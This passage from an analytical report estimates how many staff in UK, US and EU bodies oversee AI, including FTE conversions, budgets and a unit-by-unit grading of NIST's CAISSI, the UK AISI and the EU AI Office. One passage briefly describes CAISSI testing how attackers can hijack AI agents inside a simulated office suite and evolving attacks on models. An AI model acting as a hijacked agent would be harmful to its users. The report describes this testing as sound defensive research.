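DSIT again gave no staff figures. It told Parliament that the Information Commissioner's Office, Ofcom and the Intellectual Property Office did their AI work as part of wider activity, which made that work hard to separate out (Parallel Parliament). Griffith (2023), in *Treasury*, also gave no figures, but asked the financial regulators to reply to the MP directly.

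According to Parallel Parliament, the health department answered that it had given £11,774,263.82 to regulators and evaluators through a National Health Service programme. The only staff it mentioned were a taskforce of four people from the main health regulators.

Other departments reported zero on different measures. The energy department stated on Parallel Parliament that its two regulators were not directly responsible for AI and had spent nothing on regulating it. The Ministry of Defence had no dedicated AI posts in its safety regulator, but its answer on Parallel Parliament mentioned preparatory work within existing teams. Davies (2023) reported in *Department for Work and Pensions* that nobody at the Health and Safety Executive worked wholly on AI, but about ten people had contributed materially over the previous year. The Pensions Regulator also had nobody working wholly on AI. Davies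 gave no staff number for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, only a grant of £170,950 to try out AI regulation in a nuclear setting.

Several of these entries should not be recorded as 0. The energy regulators' figure is actually zero, at least for spending. The Health and Safety Executive's ten people may have amounted to half an FTE or to five, depending on what "materially" meant. Ofcom's entry should be "unknown".

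Some of the missing figures appeared within months. In September 2023 a House of Lords committee wrote directly to ten regulators. Their replies are dated October in the inquiry's list of publications, UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023). The Information Commissioner's Office now reported nine people working on AI governance and "a much larger number" on related issues. The Bank of England, which the Treasury's answer had covered, gave a figure in full-time equivalents (FTE).

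The committee had asked simpler questions about how many AI governance specialists and how many data scientists were on staff, which a personnel office can answer from its own files. To answer Powell's question about people who worked partly on AI, someone would have had to record or estimate their time. An analyst who gets no figure from a ministry should therefore ask the regulator itself, and ask separately about posts, skills and hours.

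### Turning 2,300 hours into FTE

Of the seven departments, only the Department for Business and Trade gave a figure for working time. In its answer, on Parallel Parliament, it reported that staff at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had recorded about 2,300 hours between 27 March and 2 June 2023 on one project, an initial review of foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products are built. The department put this at about 7 full-time equivalents (FTE).

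The department did not show how it converted 2,300 hours into 7 FTE, but the figure is consistent with the working time available. The ten-week period included five public holidays, one of them for the King's coronation, which left 45 working days, or about 333 hours for someone on a 37-hour week. Dividing 2,300 by 333 gives 6.9. The 7 FTE is therefore the rate of work during those ten weeks.

Measured over a full year, the same 2,300 hours come to much less, about 1.4 FTE. A year has about 260 weekdays. Subtracting 33 for leave and public holidays and another ten for sickness and training leaves 217 days, or roughly 1,600 hours, for each full-time employee.

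The CMA had 7 people on the review that spring, but a count of a year's work across several regulators should start from 1.4 FTE, which is what the CMA had spent by 2 June. The review was still unfinished, so the total for the year was presumably higher, and it would have reached 7 if the CMA had kept up the same pace for twelve months. The annual figure for this project therefore lies between 1.4 and 7 FTE, and using 7 in an annual total without checking could overstate the project's contribution by a factor of five.

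The activity needs checking as well as the period. The hours cover one project, and the department said other CMA work might be directly or indirectly relevant to AI. It could not separate out AI work at its other bodies, such as the Office for Product Safety and Standards. A competition authority's market review also differs from testing models for dangerous abilities, so even an accurate 1.4 FTE might add almost nothing to a weighted count.

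### Why specialists are not oversight time

Ofcom's best-known figure from the same year looks much larger. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) records a hearing on 25 October at which the committee's chair asked Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, whether it had a dedicated AI team. She replied that Ofcom had started with about 15 people on large language models five years earlier and now had about 50 people with AI expertise. When the chair described them as 50 people "dedicated to AI", she corrected him, saying they were dedicated to data science and machine learning. They made up 3.7% of Ofcom's staff of about 1,350.

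Computer Weekly's *UK regulators confident they are ready for AI safety governance* reported this as a "team of AI experts" numbering about 50. The wording is understandable, since Dawes herself had used the phrase "AI expertise", but she had also told MPs that the work was spread across the whole organisation, not confined to one team. A reader could easily conclude that Ofcom had 50 people overseeing AI.

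Dawes did not tell the committee how the 50 spent their time. A data scientist at a communications regulator might examine a social media company's algorithms or forecast demand for radio spectrum. The 50 would amount to 5 FTE if they spent a tenth of their time overseeing AI, and 40 FTE if they spent four-fifths. The count also leaves out any lawyers and policy staff who worked on AI, whose time would add to either figure.

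The Bank of England reported both skills and regulatory time. Cunliffe and Woods (2023), two of its deputy governors, told the Lords committee that the Bank had 82 data-scientist roles. Of these, 37 were in monetary policy and 30 in the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. But when the committee asked about AI governance, they cited a financial technology team of about 8 FTE, of which about 1.5 FTE was spent on regulating AI. Using the number of data-scientist roles to estimate regulatory time would therefore have overstated it by a factor of about 55.

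The 1.5 FTE figure understates the Bank's total work on the subject. About 40 colleagues had also helped with a discussion paper on AI for around six months, alongside their other duties. If each gave 5% of their time, that adds 1 FTE over a year (40 × 0.05 × 0.5), and if each gave 25%, it adds 5. Assuming the core team was the same size then, a fair range for the year of the paper is 2.5 to 6.5 FTE. The upper end is more than four times the official figure but less than a tenth of the number of data scientists.

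The same gap appears across the ten regulators in the House of Lords staffing table. Their entries add up to at least 236 data scientists and machine-learning experts, but the table clearly identifies only 12 people as working on AI governance or regulation: nine at the Information Commissioner's Office, 1.5 at the medicines regulator and 1.5 at the Bank. The Financial Conduct Authority's staff are hard to classify because it listed three people in an AI lab, five on emerging technology and nine on test schemes for new products that increasingly involved AI. Including all 17 would raise the total to 29.

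A regulator with a zero in the governance column may still have had staff doing governance work. The CMA reported no AI governance specialists, only months after its staff had logged 2,300 hours on foundation models. Ofcom also reported none, but said its related work drew on more than 20 people. Some regulators counted only permanent posts as specialists and treated everything else as a contribution from the wider staff.

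The CMA and Ofcom figures describe 2023, so they are useful as history but too old to estimate Britain's current AI oversight capacity. Newer statements don't measure working time either. At the February 2026 hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), an uncorrected transcript, Ofcom's Andrew Breeze reported around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. He didn't say whether the 60 were among the 100, so the total could be about 100 or about 160.

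Even Ofcom's growth since 2023 is unclear. It had added ten AI specialists if the starting figure is the 50 that Dawes gave MPs, but none if it is the 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts in the Lords table, which was based on a letter from earlier in the same month as her evidence.

Ministers' more recent answers are less useful for counting staff. Murray (2026), in *Information Commissioner's Office*, answered a question about rising staff numbers since 2017 by saying that the regulator is independent and sets its own staffing levels. Smyth (2025), in *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency*, reported that the medicines regulator had identified 20 possible internal uses of AI during 2024. That figure does not show how many people check AI in medical devices.

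### American lists of AI uses

The United States keeps much longer lists of this kind. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses every year. In December 2023, GAO reported that these inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses and included incomplete and inaccurate entries. By July 2025, agencies had carried out only four of GAO's 35 recommendations on federal AI requirements.

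An inventory counts projects, so its total doesn't show how many people work on them. One official might oversee fifty chatbots, a single fraud detector might have fifty engineers, and a planned use may have no staff. Even a perfect inventory would lead an analyst mainly to people who buy, build or approve AI for the government, and most of them do AI work other than oversight.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 requirements that apply across the federal government or affect all of it. Agencies must keep the inventories, appoint a chief AI officer, write policies for their own use of AI, and follow new rules for buying it. The White House budget office must provide guidance and training, and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, must help them acquire AI.

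A few requirements concern AI outside government. NIST has to develop technical standards and a framework for managing AI risks that companies can also use. But most of the list concerns whether the government uses AI competently and carefully. If 30 agencies each had a chief AI officer with three assistants, a broad count of overseers would include 120 more people, none of whom examines a frontier developer.

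The word "oversight" in the report can mislead for the same reason. GAO describes ten oversight and advisory groups, but their main tasks include coordinating federal research, advising the President and spreading good practice between agencies. Their members often hold other government jobs. One committee, for instance, rotates one co-chair seat among the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. Counting every seat would therefore count some officials two or three times.

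GAO looked only for government-wide requirements, so its catalogue could omit work that one agency does alone, such as enforcing export controls on chips. The catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the government does little to oversee frontier AI. It also describes requirements at one point in time, and they can change. President Biden's October 2023 order placed more than 100 requirements on agencies, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. An analyst who relied on the old order would look for staff assigned to duties that may no longer exist.

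### Errors in the adding up

Adding accurate staff figures can still produce a wrong total if two bodies count the same people. Suppose a data regulator reports 30 AI staff, including five on loan to a testing institute, and the institute reports 25, including the same five. The reports add up to 55, but there are only 50 people. The five should be counted only at the institute, where they do the work. The four-person health taskforce carries the same risk, because its members came from regulators that may also have listed them. Interagency security task forces carry it on a larger scale.

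Counting approved posts can also inflate staff figures. If an office has filled 35 of its 50 approved posts, using the approved number overstates its headcount by 43%. The British medicines regulator told the Lords committee that it had 1.5 AI governance specialists and planned to hire three more AI specialists. Counting the planned hires as current staff would have tripled its recorded capacity.

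Leaving out contractors makes a total too low. If a testing team has 20 full-time employees and ten contractors who each work half the year, its capacity is 25 FTE, and a count of employees alone leaves out a fifth of it. Contractors can also make a total too high if the agency that pays them and the laboratory that employs them both report their time.

Mixing figures from different years causes the largest errors after a reorganisation. Suppose agency A had 100 AI staff in 2023 and agency B had 50, and 20 people then moved from A to B. In 2025, A had 80 and B had 70, so the total was still 150. Adding A's 2023 figure to B's 2025 figure gives 170, while adding A's 2025 figure to B's 2023 figure gives 130. Neither total is correct for any year, even though all the figures came from official sources.

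Dividing the health department's £11.77 million by an assumed cost per person doesn't produce a usable count of overseers. The money would pay for 196 person-years at £60,000 each, or 98 at £120,000. But part of it went on exploring the use of synthetic data and on improving the system for reporting problems with medicines and devices, and the department didn't state in its answer how many years the spending covered. The only staff the department had mentioned were the four people on the taskforce.

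Converting a budget into a staff count is more defensible when the budget covers a single year and the agency states how much goes to pay. A testing office with $10 million a year that spends $6 million on salaries and benefits can afford 30 people at $200,000 each, or 20 at $300,000. Assuming that the whole $10 million went to pay would raise those counts to 50 and 33. For bodies that test frontier models, the share spent on pay can matter as much as the salary, because they may also spend heavily on computing. If an agency doesn't publish that share, it is better to leave its budget in dollars.

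## Standards bodies and government AI testing institutes

NIST, the American standards agency, has three groups working on AI, only one of which tests frontier models. NIST (2026) described these groups in a March briefing for its outside advisers. CAISSI, then called CAISI, evaluates models. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) works on AI measurement methods, guidelines and technical standards. Enterprise AI manages NIST's own use of AI, including meeting transcription, coding assistants and AI suppliers' licences. It oversees nobody outside NIST, so its staff do AI work other than oversight.

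### What CAISSI and the laboratory do

CAISSI tests models for dangerous abilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology, which is direct work. It also studies how attackers can turn AI agents against their users. For one project, it built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested how easily someone could hijack an agent working there. Another of its systems automatically evolves attacks on a model, which measures how much effort an attacker would need.

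The centre spends some of its time on work other than catastrophic risk. The March briefing says its focus areas include spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI sell abroad and tracking competition with China. Its evaluations of Chinese models cover Communist Party talking points as well as security holes. According to NIST's page on CAISI, the centre also represents the United States internationally against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". For a weighted count, perhaps 60% to 90% of its time bears on catastrophic risk, but this is a guess based on a list of tasks, and time records could easily change it.

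CAISI draws on expertise from other agencies through TRAINS, a taskforce it chairs. The other members are the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. In a May announcement, NIST (2026) said that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly comment on them. Like other staff on loan, these evaluators are counted at the organization where they do the work.

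ITL's AI work is broader and mostly less related to catastrophic risk. The laboratory evaluates systems that generate text, images, video and code, and offers companies resources for judging the effects of their AI products. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Staff making that revision count as doing other AI work, even though the document's title includes "AI risk".

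Parts of ITL's programme do count. Its planned cybersecurity profile for AI covers securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Time spent on resisting these attackers is supporting work under the rule for infrastructure inspectors, because it prepares likely targets for attacks that AI has changed.

### Funding and headcount at NIST

ITL is far bigger than CAISI, but its AI staff are hard to count separately. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that $84 million would be less than half of ITL's budget, which means the laboratory's budget is more than $168 million a year. Much of that pays for computing research unrelated to AI.

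*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on Granted AI's company blog, puts NIST's AI funding for fiscal year 2026 at $55 million, including $10 million for CAISSI. The remaining $45 million would pay for at most about 130 people at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, including overheads. But this breakdown is doubtful, because the post also calls the whole $55 million the operating budget of the government's main contact with the AI industry, which is CAISSI's role. ITL's AI staff should be listed as "unknown", with 130 as a rough indication of scale.

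CAISI's own budget for fiscal year 2026 is reported as either $10 million or about $15 million, and both figures are correct. Congress appropriated $10 million. The higher figure, given by IFP and Transformer, adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The centre spread the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan had a narrower purpose than CAISI's full mission, but it covered model testing, so it belongs in a measure of what the centre could spend in 2026.

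That fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the safer figure for late 2026 is $10 million, which ABC News gave in November. The administration had asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing, work on Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP estimates that $26 million would fund a minimal version of the centre and $84 million would fund a version that could do everything the Action Plan assigns to it.

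Neither NIST's March briefing nor its page on CAISI gives a headcount, perhaps partly because the number depends on who counts as staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations, and only the federal jobs would reliably appear in personnel records.

One way to estimate staff numbers is from the budget. IFP assumes $350,000 per technical employee, then adds 10% for other overheads and a further 18% for contracts and computing, which brings the total to about $450,000. At $350,000 to $450,000 per person, $15 million pays for 33 to 43 people and $10 million for 22 to 29. IFP's figures come from its plan for a larger centre, so the real costs may differ.

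A comparison with Britain's AISI gives an upper limit for CAISSI's staff. Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. AISI had about 250 people in August 2025, and if that number still held, CAISSI had fewer than about 83. It could hardly pay for 80 people with $15 million unless guest researchers and officials on loan made up much of the total. A fair estimate is 20 to 80 people, with better support for the lower half of that range.

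### CAISSI in late 2026

CAISI has kept its access to models through a year of upheaval. In May, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department later that month removed the section of its website describing the agreements, without giving a reason. In August, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the three companies from May as developers the centre worked with.

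In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let the centre publish again where possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISSI's public reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

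The halt can't have been total, because in late November NIST's page on CAISI listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the press first reported the order. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the rule. Either way, a shortage of reports on American models is poor evidence that nobody is testing them. Transformer's sources said in July that testing continued.

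The centre has also changed leaders often. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has been the centre's acting director since August.

In October the Singapore broadcaster CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. If the centre has 30 people, moving three would cut its headcount by a tenth, and its experience by more than that, without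 reducing the government's total.

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could lead officials to soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Events in June suggest why more attention would help. When the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had apparently tested one of them only days before it went offline. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's findings seem to have had little influence on them.

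The third of the five questions is whether CAISSI can act. CAISSI has no legal power over developers, so its work reduces risk only if a company fixes the problems it finds or someone with authority listens. A line to the White House could make it more likely that someone with authority listens, but could also leave the centre less free to report bad news. Neither effect would change the number of testers.

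### How a standard could reduce catastrophic risk

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something, such as test a model or secure a building. NIST usually can't make companies follow one. A standard has to pass through several stages before it affects catastrophic risk, and it can fail at each stage.

Anyone who steals a dangerous model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Under the Action Plan, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to lead the creation of new standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST said in its March briefing that it planned to hold a workshop with industry, find the gaps in existing standards, draft a baseline with optional additions for higher security, and build on its existing catalogue of cybersecurity controls.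 It also said it would have to balance security against speed of construction, among other factors.

A draft standard has no effect until someone uses it. Data-centre operators might adopt it voluntarily because customers or insurers ask for it, or because it saves them from writing their own rules. A government could then make it a contract condition for any company that wants to host a defence agency's models. A law could require it of every developer above a certain size. With each step, fewer of the companies that most need the standard can avoid it. The risk of theft falls only if the controls would stop a capable thief, and wide adoption doesn't prove that they would.

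NIST has tried to shorten the drafting stage. Under its "zero drafts" pilot, staff write a complete text and submit it to the private organisations that develop standards, so that their committees start with a draft. The first two outlines cover testing and the documentation of data and models. Neither is specifically about catastrophe, though a common testing method could make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

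The European Union ties voluntary guidance more directly to law. Farrell and Emborg (2024), in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, describe a code that the AI Office developed with companies, academics and other outsiders, and that providers can use to comply with the AI Act. Providers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet their duties under the Act either way. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that companies have an incentive to sign because signatories can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, but Meta had not.

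The AI Office also coordinates with the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI on harmonised standards, as OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) notes. Laws that rely on standards can be delayed until those standards are ready. Christoph reports that the Commission tied its proposed delay of the rules for high-risk AI systems partly to whether standards were ready. Most of those rules concern uses such as hiring or credit, but a rule for frontier AI could also be delayed if it depended on an unfinished standard.

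A staff count should include the same hours whatever stage a standard has reached. Three people who spend a year on data-centre security supply 3 FTE of supporting work, whether operators adopt their text or ignore it. An estimate of how much risk the work removes would need a discount for the chance of failure at each stage. If a standard had a 50% chance of being adopted, then a 50% chance of becoming binding, then a 50% chance of its controls working, only one in eight would become a binding rule that prevents model theft. Some would still help through voluntary use, even without a binding rule.

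The best argument for counting standards staff is that a single good standard could make every large developer harder to steal from, which no number of extra model testers would do. But this argument supports counting only a few of them, because a standard takes a handful of specialists to write and most people in a standards body work on something else.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is the largest of the dedicated bodies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives its size as around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. AISI reached that size in under two years. It helped that AISI was designed to be free of much civil service procedure, paid above ordinary government scales, and was willing to hire almost any nationality for many technical posts.

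AISI tests models for developers, mostly before release, and looks for weaknesses in the models' safeguards. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. This is some evidence that AISI's testing is more effective, though developers choose what to publish, and CAISSI's findings may have stayed confidential.

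AISI can't give orders to developers, so its results matter only if the developer fixes the problems it finds or another part of government acts on them. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence than CAISI because it contributes to regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. These connections meet the condition that a team can act through a partner, but they depend heavily on who holds the posts.

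Transformer puts CAISI's funding at $15 million and AISI's budget at "almost six times" that, which implies a little under $90 million. The Associated Press starts from $10 million and reports a ratio of eight, which implies about $80 million. Both ratios therefore probably describe a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year, and they differ mainly in whether the writer included the American loan.

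An annual budget of $80 million to $90 million for AISI's 250 people comes to $320,000 to $360,000 each, close to IFP's figure for the full cost of an American technical employee. The budget and headcount are therefore plausible together, although they come from different years. A larger figure also cited, £100 million (about $135 million), is AISI's initial funding. Using it as the annual budget would overstate yearly spending by at least half.

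The size of AISI's lead over CAISSI is less certain for staff than for funding. AISI is about six times as large if CAISSI has 40 people, and about three times as large if CAISSI has 80. Transformer's "more than three times" is true in both cases.

AISI has 160 staff who aren't technical. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical and policy staff, and describes this as in line with AISI. By that ratio, AISI would have between 23 and 36 support workers, so most of the 160 must do other work, presumably policy, research management, grants or work with other governments. Counting only technical staff would give a total of 90, while leaving out only support workers would give at least 214.

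Neither count is wrong, but the same rule has to apply to other bodies. The simplest rule is to count a dedicated body's managers and support staff along with its testers, since the testing would stop without them, and to print the technical figure beside the total. By that rule, AISI had 250 people in 2025. Perhaps 70% to 95% of their time was direct work, which would be 175 to 238 FTE if all of them worked full time. These percentages are rough judgements based on AISI's focus on advanced models, with an allowance for its other research.

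### The EU AI Office, unit by unit

The European Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024. More than two years later, it was still the only one of the three bodies with power over developers. It also had the most staff working on things other than overseeing them.

*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández, June 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the key figures in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament. The Commission's web page on the Office gives an older figure of more than 125 staff.

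Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from around the start of August, gives a combined staff of 71 for the AI Safety unit and the AI Regulation and Compliance unit. Subtracting the AI Safety unit's 40 leaves about 30 for compliance, perhaps slightly fewer, because Virkkunen's figure was "over 40" and the unit may have grown since.

That leaves about 70 people in the rest of the Office. The EU's data portal lists four other units, which cover health and the life sciences, excellence in AI and robotics, "societal good", and innovation and policy coordination. EUbusiness describes the work of two of them. The societal-good unit promotes international projects on weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and digital models for reconstruction. The innovation unit tracks investment, encourages businesses to use AI, supports the computing centres that the EU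 calls AI Factories, and backs regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision.

Counting 140 people as Europe's supervisors of frontier models therefore gives a figure about twice the staff of the two enforcement units and three and a half times that of the safety unit. The label "frontier" does not reliably identify supervisory work either. In July 2026 the European Commission published expert findings for the AI Office on frontier AI, but they covered how Europe could gain access to the technology and benefit from it, which is industrial policy.

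The two enforcement units gained much stronger powers on 2 August 2026. As Christoph explains, the AI Office can now demand documents from a developer of general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough or its scientific advisers raise an alarm, the office can evaluate the model and require access, including to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require changes, restrict the model or have the provider withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

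The AI Safety unit looks at how the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so its work is clearly direct. The share of its time that counts as direct work may be less than 100%, because the AI Act's systemic risks include threats to fundamental rights. A range of 80% to 100% gives 32 to 40 FTE.

The compliance unit is harder to grade. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and someone has to check both. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built by the provider of the underlying model, along with AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most other systems. The Council of the EU has published a diagram showing that the Office's share of this work extends well beyond the models themselves. A lawyer in the unit might prepare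 an order against a model that helps people build weapons and also deal with unlabelled deepfakes.

If the compliance unit spends 20% to 60% of its time on work relevant to catastrophic risk, its 30 people count as 6 to 18 FTE. Adding the safety unit gives a weighted total of 38 to 58 FTE for the Office, between a quarter and two-fifths of its headcount. The compliance share is the weakest input. An answer to a parliamentary question about how many cases the unit had opened under the systemic-risk rules would improve that estimate considerably.

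The Office is also supported by a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. The panel can warn the Office about a systemic risk, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. According to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), national authorities can also ask the panel for advice. If each expert gave ten days a year, the panel would supply under 3 FTE. A separate advisory forum includes companies, start-ups, campaigners and academics, who aren't government staff and shouldn't be counted.

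### Planned posts and recommended numbers

Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts to open across the two enforcement units during 2027. If the Commission filled them all and nobody left, the units would have about 111 people.

In September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to at least 160. In June 2026 Virkkunen still put the figure at "more than 140". In November 2025 MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 extra staff, but part of their work would be to run a regulatory sandbox. Adding all three announcements to the current total would count some posts twice and include others that were never filled.

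Transformer's 2025 article describes the obstacles to hiring. Recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, which is good pay for most European jobs but a small fraction of what leading AI companies offer. Recruits must be EU citizens, hiring takes months, and there is some pressure to balance nationalities. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI during 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that people who understand AI agents are in especially short supply, and notes that member states are trying to hire from the same pool.

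According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, the office's original plan for 140 employees included 60 people who already worked for the Commission. They brought useful experience of EU law, but a comparison of EU staffing before and after 2024 should count only the other 80 as new posts.

People disagree about how many staff the Office needs, and the figures are easy to confuse. Pour Demain, a think tank that works on EU AI policy, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph's account of its report. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. A separate figure of 160 is the total staff the Office would have had if its 2025 hiring had gone to plan.

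The two figures of 160 describe different things. Pour Demain's recommendation is most fairly compared with the 71 people in the enforcement units, who supervise models, and the EU has less than half the staff it calls for. The recommendation looks almost met only when compared with the Office's total of 140. If all 40 posts were filled in 2027, the EU would still be about 49 short with three years to go. Measured against Voss's target, the gap would be 89. These gaps are wider if the compliance unit's work on copyright and platforms doesn't count as supervising models.

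Neither target is evidence of how many people the job requires. Both come from people who want stricter supervision, and a target is only as reliable as the list of tasks it is based on. Still, *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice also doubted that the EU had the resources to enforce its rules.

### Grades for each unit

The grades below come from applying the five questions to each unit's current work. Staff figures are for 2026, except AISI's, and the shares of time are the rough judgements explained above.

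| Unit | People | Main grade | Share of time on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | 20 to 80 | Direct work | 60% to 90% |
| ITL's AI staff | Unknown | Other AI work, with some supporting work | Small |
| NIST Enterprise AI | Unknown | Other AI work | None |
| UK AISI (August 2025) | About 250 | Direct work | 70% to 95% |
| EU AI Safety unit | Over 40 | Direct work | 80% to 100% |
| EU AI Regulation and Compliance unit | About 30 | Direct work and other AI work | 20% to 60% |
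| The AI Office's four other units | About 70 | Other AI work | Little or none |
| EU scientific panel | 60 outside experts | Supporting work, or direct work during an evaluation | A few days each |

It is better to keep CAISSI's grade as direct work and mark its power to act as doubtful. Its testers examine unreleased models nearly every week, and developers use their findings to improve safeguards. The grade is open to challenge because direct work requires some way to act, and CAISSI has no legal powers and its findings had little effect on the one big decision of the summer. But moving it to the reserve would count its weak influence as a lack of staff.

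A few people in the AI Office's other units could also be worth listing by name. Someone in the health and life sciences unit may know enough biology to judge whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, and a robotics specialist may understand how agents behave in the physical world. They would be reserve capacity if the Office had arranged for them to join the safety unit in an emergency. This should be easier to arrange for them than for an official in another ministry, because they already work in the same organisation.

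## Sector, competition and data-protection regulators

Regulators usually encounter AI as part of a product or decision, such as a body scanner, a car or a lending decision. Many have more staff and stronger legal powers than the testing institutes, but hardly any have authority over the underlying model. Their work can still be relevant to catastrophic risk if it protects a likely target, makes a developer hand over internal documents or cuts off a dangerous service.

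### AI products in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software intended to diagnose or treat disease, usually before its maker can sell it. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird from around the start of 2026, notes that the FDA has agreed on principles with its British and Canadian counterparts for AI devices that change after approval. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on a frontier model submits the tool to the FDA, but the model's developer does not have to file anything.

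American car makers certify their own vehicles, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has strong powers to act when it finds a defect in cars already on the road. In December 2023, after the agency had investigated its driver-assistance system, Tesla recalled about two million cars and fixed them with a software update. Financial regulators are even further from the technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces investment laws, and in 2024 it penalised two investment advisers for advertising AI that they did not use, which its lawyers could establish without understanding an AI model.

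Bird & Bird reported that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had taken no enforcement action over AI, and that its chief executive had promised to pursue only "egregious failures that are not dealt with". The authority had focused on schemes that let firms test AI products under supervision. Britain's medicines regulator ran a similar scheme for AI medical devices.

Ofcom (2026), in its AI plan for 2026/27, describes its rules as focused on consumer outcomes, so that companies in its sectors can deploy AI without asking for approval. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom applies this approach to online safety by asking whether a service is a platform where users share content, a search engine or a pornography provider, and then whether the content is illegal or harmful to children. It could investigate the Grok chatbot on X because X is a social network.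 Breeze conceded that some other chatbots and image generators were not clearly covered by the law. A private conversation in which a chatbot explains how to enhance a virus could easily fall outside it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses nuclear sites and can stop operators from running plants it considers unsafe. An operator that wants to use AI to help monitor a reactor has to show that the plant stays safe if the software is wrong. The regulator's inspectors can judge that without knowing what else the model could do.

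| Regulator | What its AI work examines | When it can act | Power over the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FDA | AI in medical devices | Before and after sale | None |
| US vehicle-safety agency | Automated driving and driver assistance | After a defect appears | None |
| US SEC | Claims about AI, and its use in investment | After a breach | None |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | Financial firms' use of AI | Mostly after a failure | None |
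| Ofcom | AI in online services, telecoms and broadcasting | Mostly after deployment | None |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | AI at nuclear sites | Before and during operation | None |

The last column applies to general-purpose models. A car maker's own driving model is part of the car, so the vehicle-safety agency can reach it through a recall.

A regulator's inclusion on an official list proves little about its capacity to oversee AI. The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) gathered plans from 13 regulators, including the nuclear regulator, the Bank of England, and the bodies that oversee school inspections, exams and legal services. Counting an AI team from each would put staff who work on reactor safety in the same total as staff who work on cheating in coursework.

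### Regulators that protect likely targets

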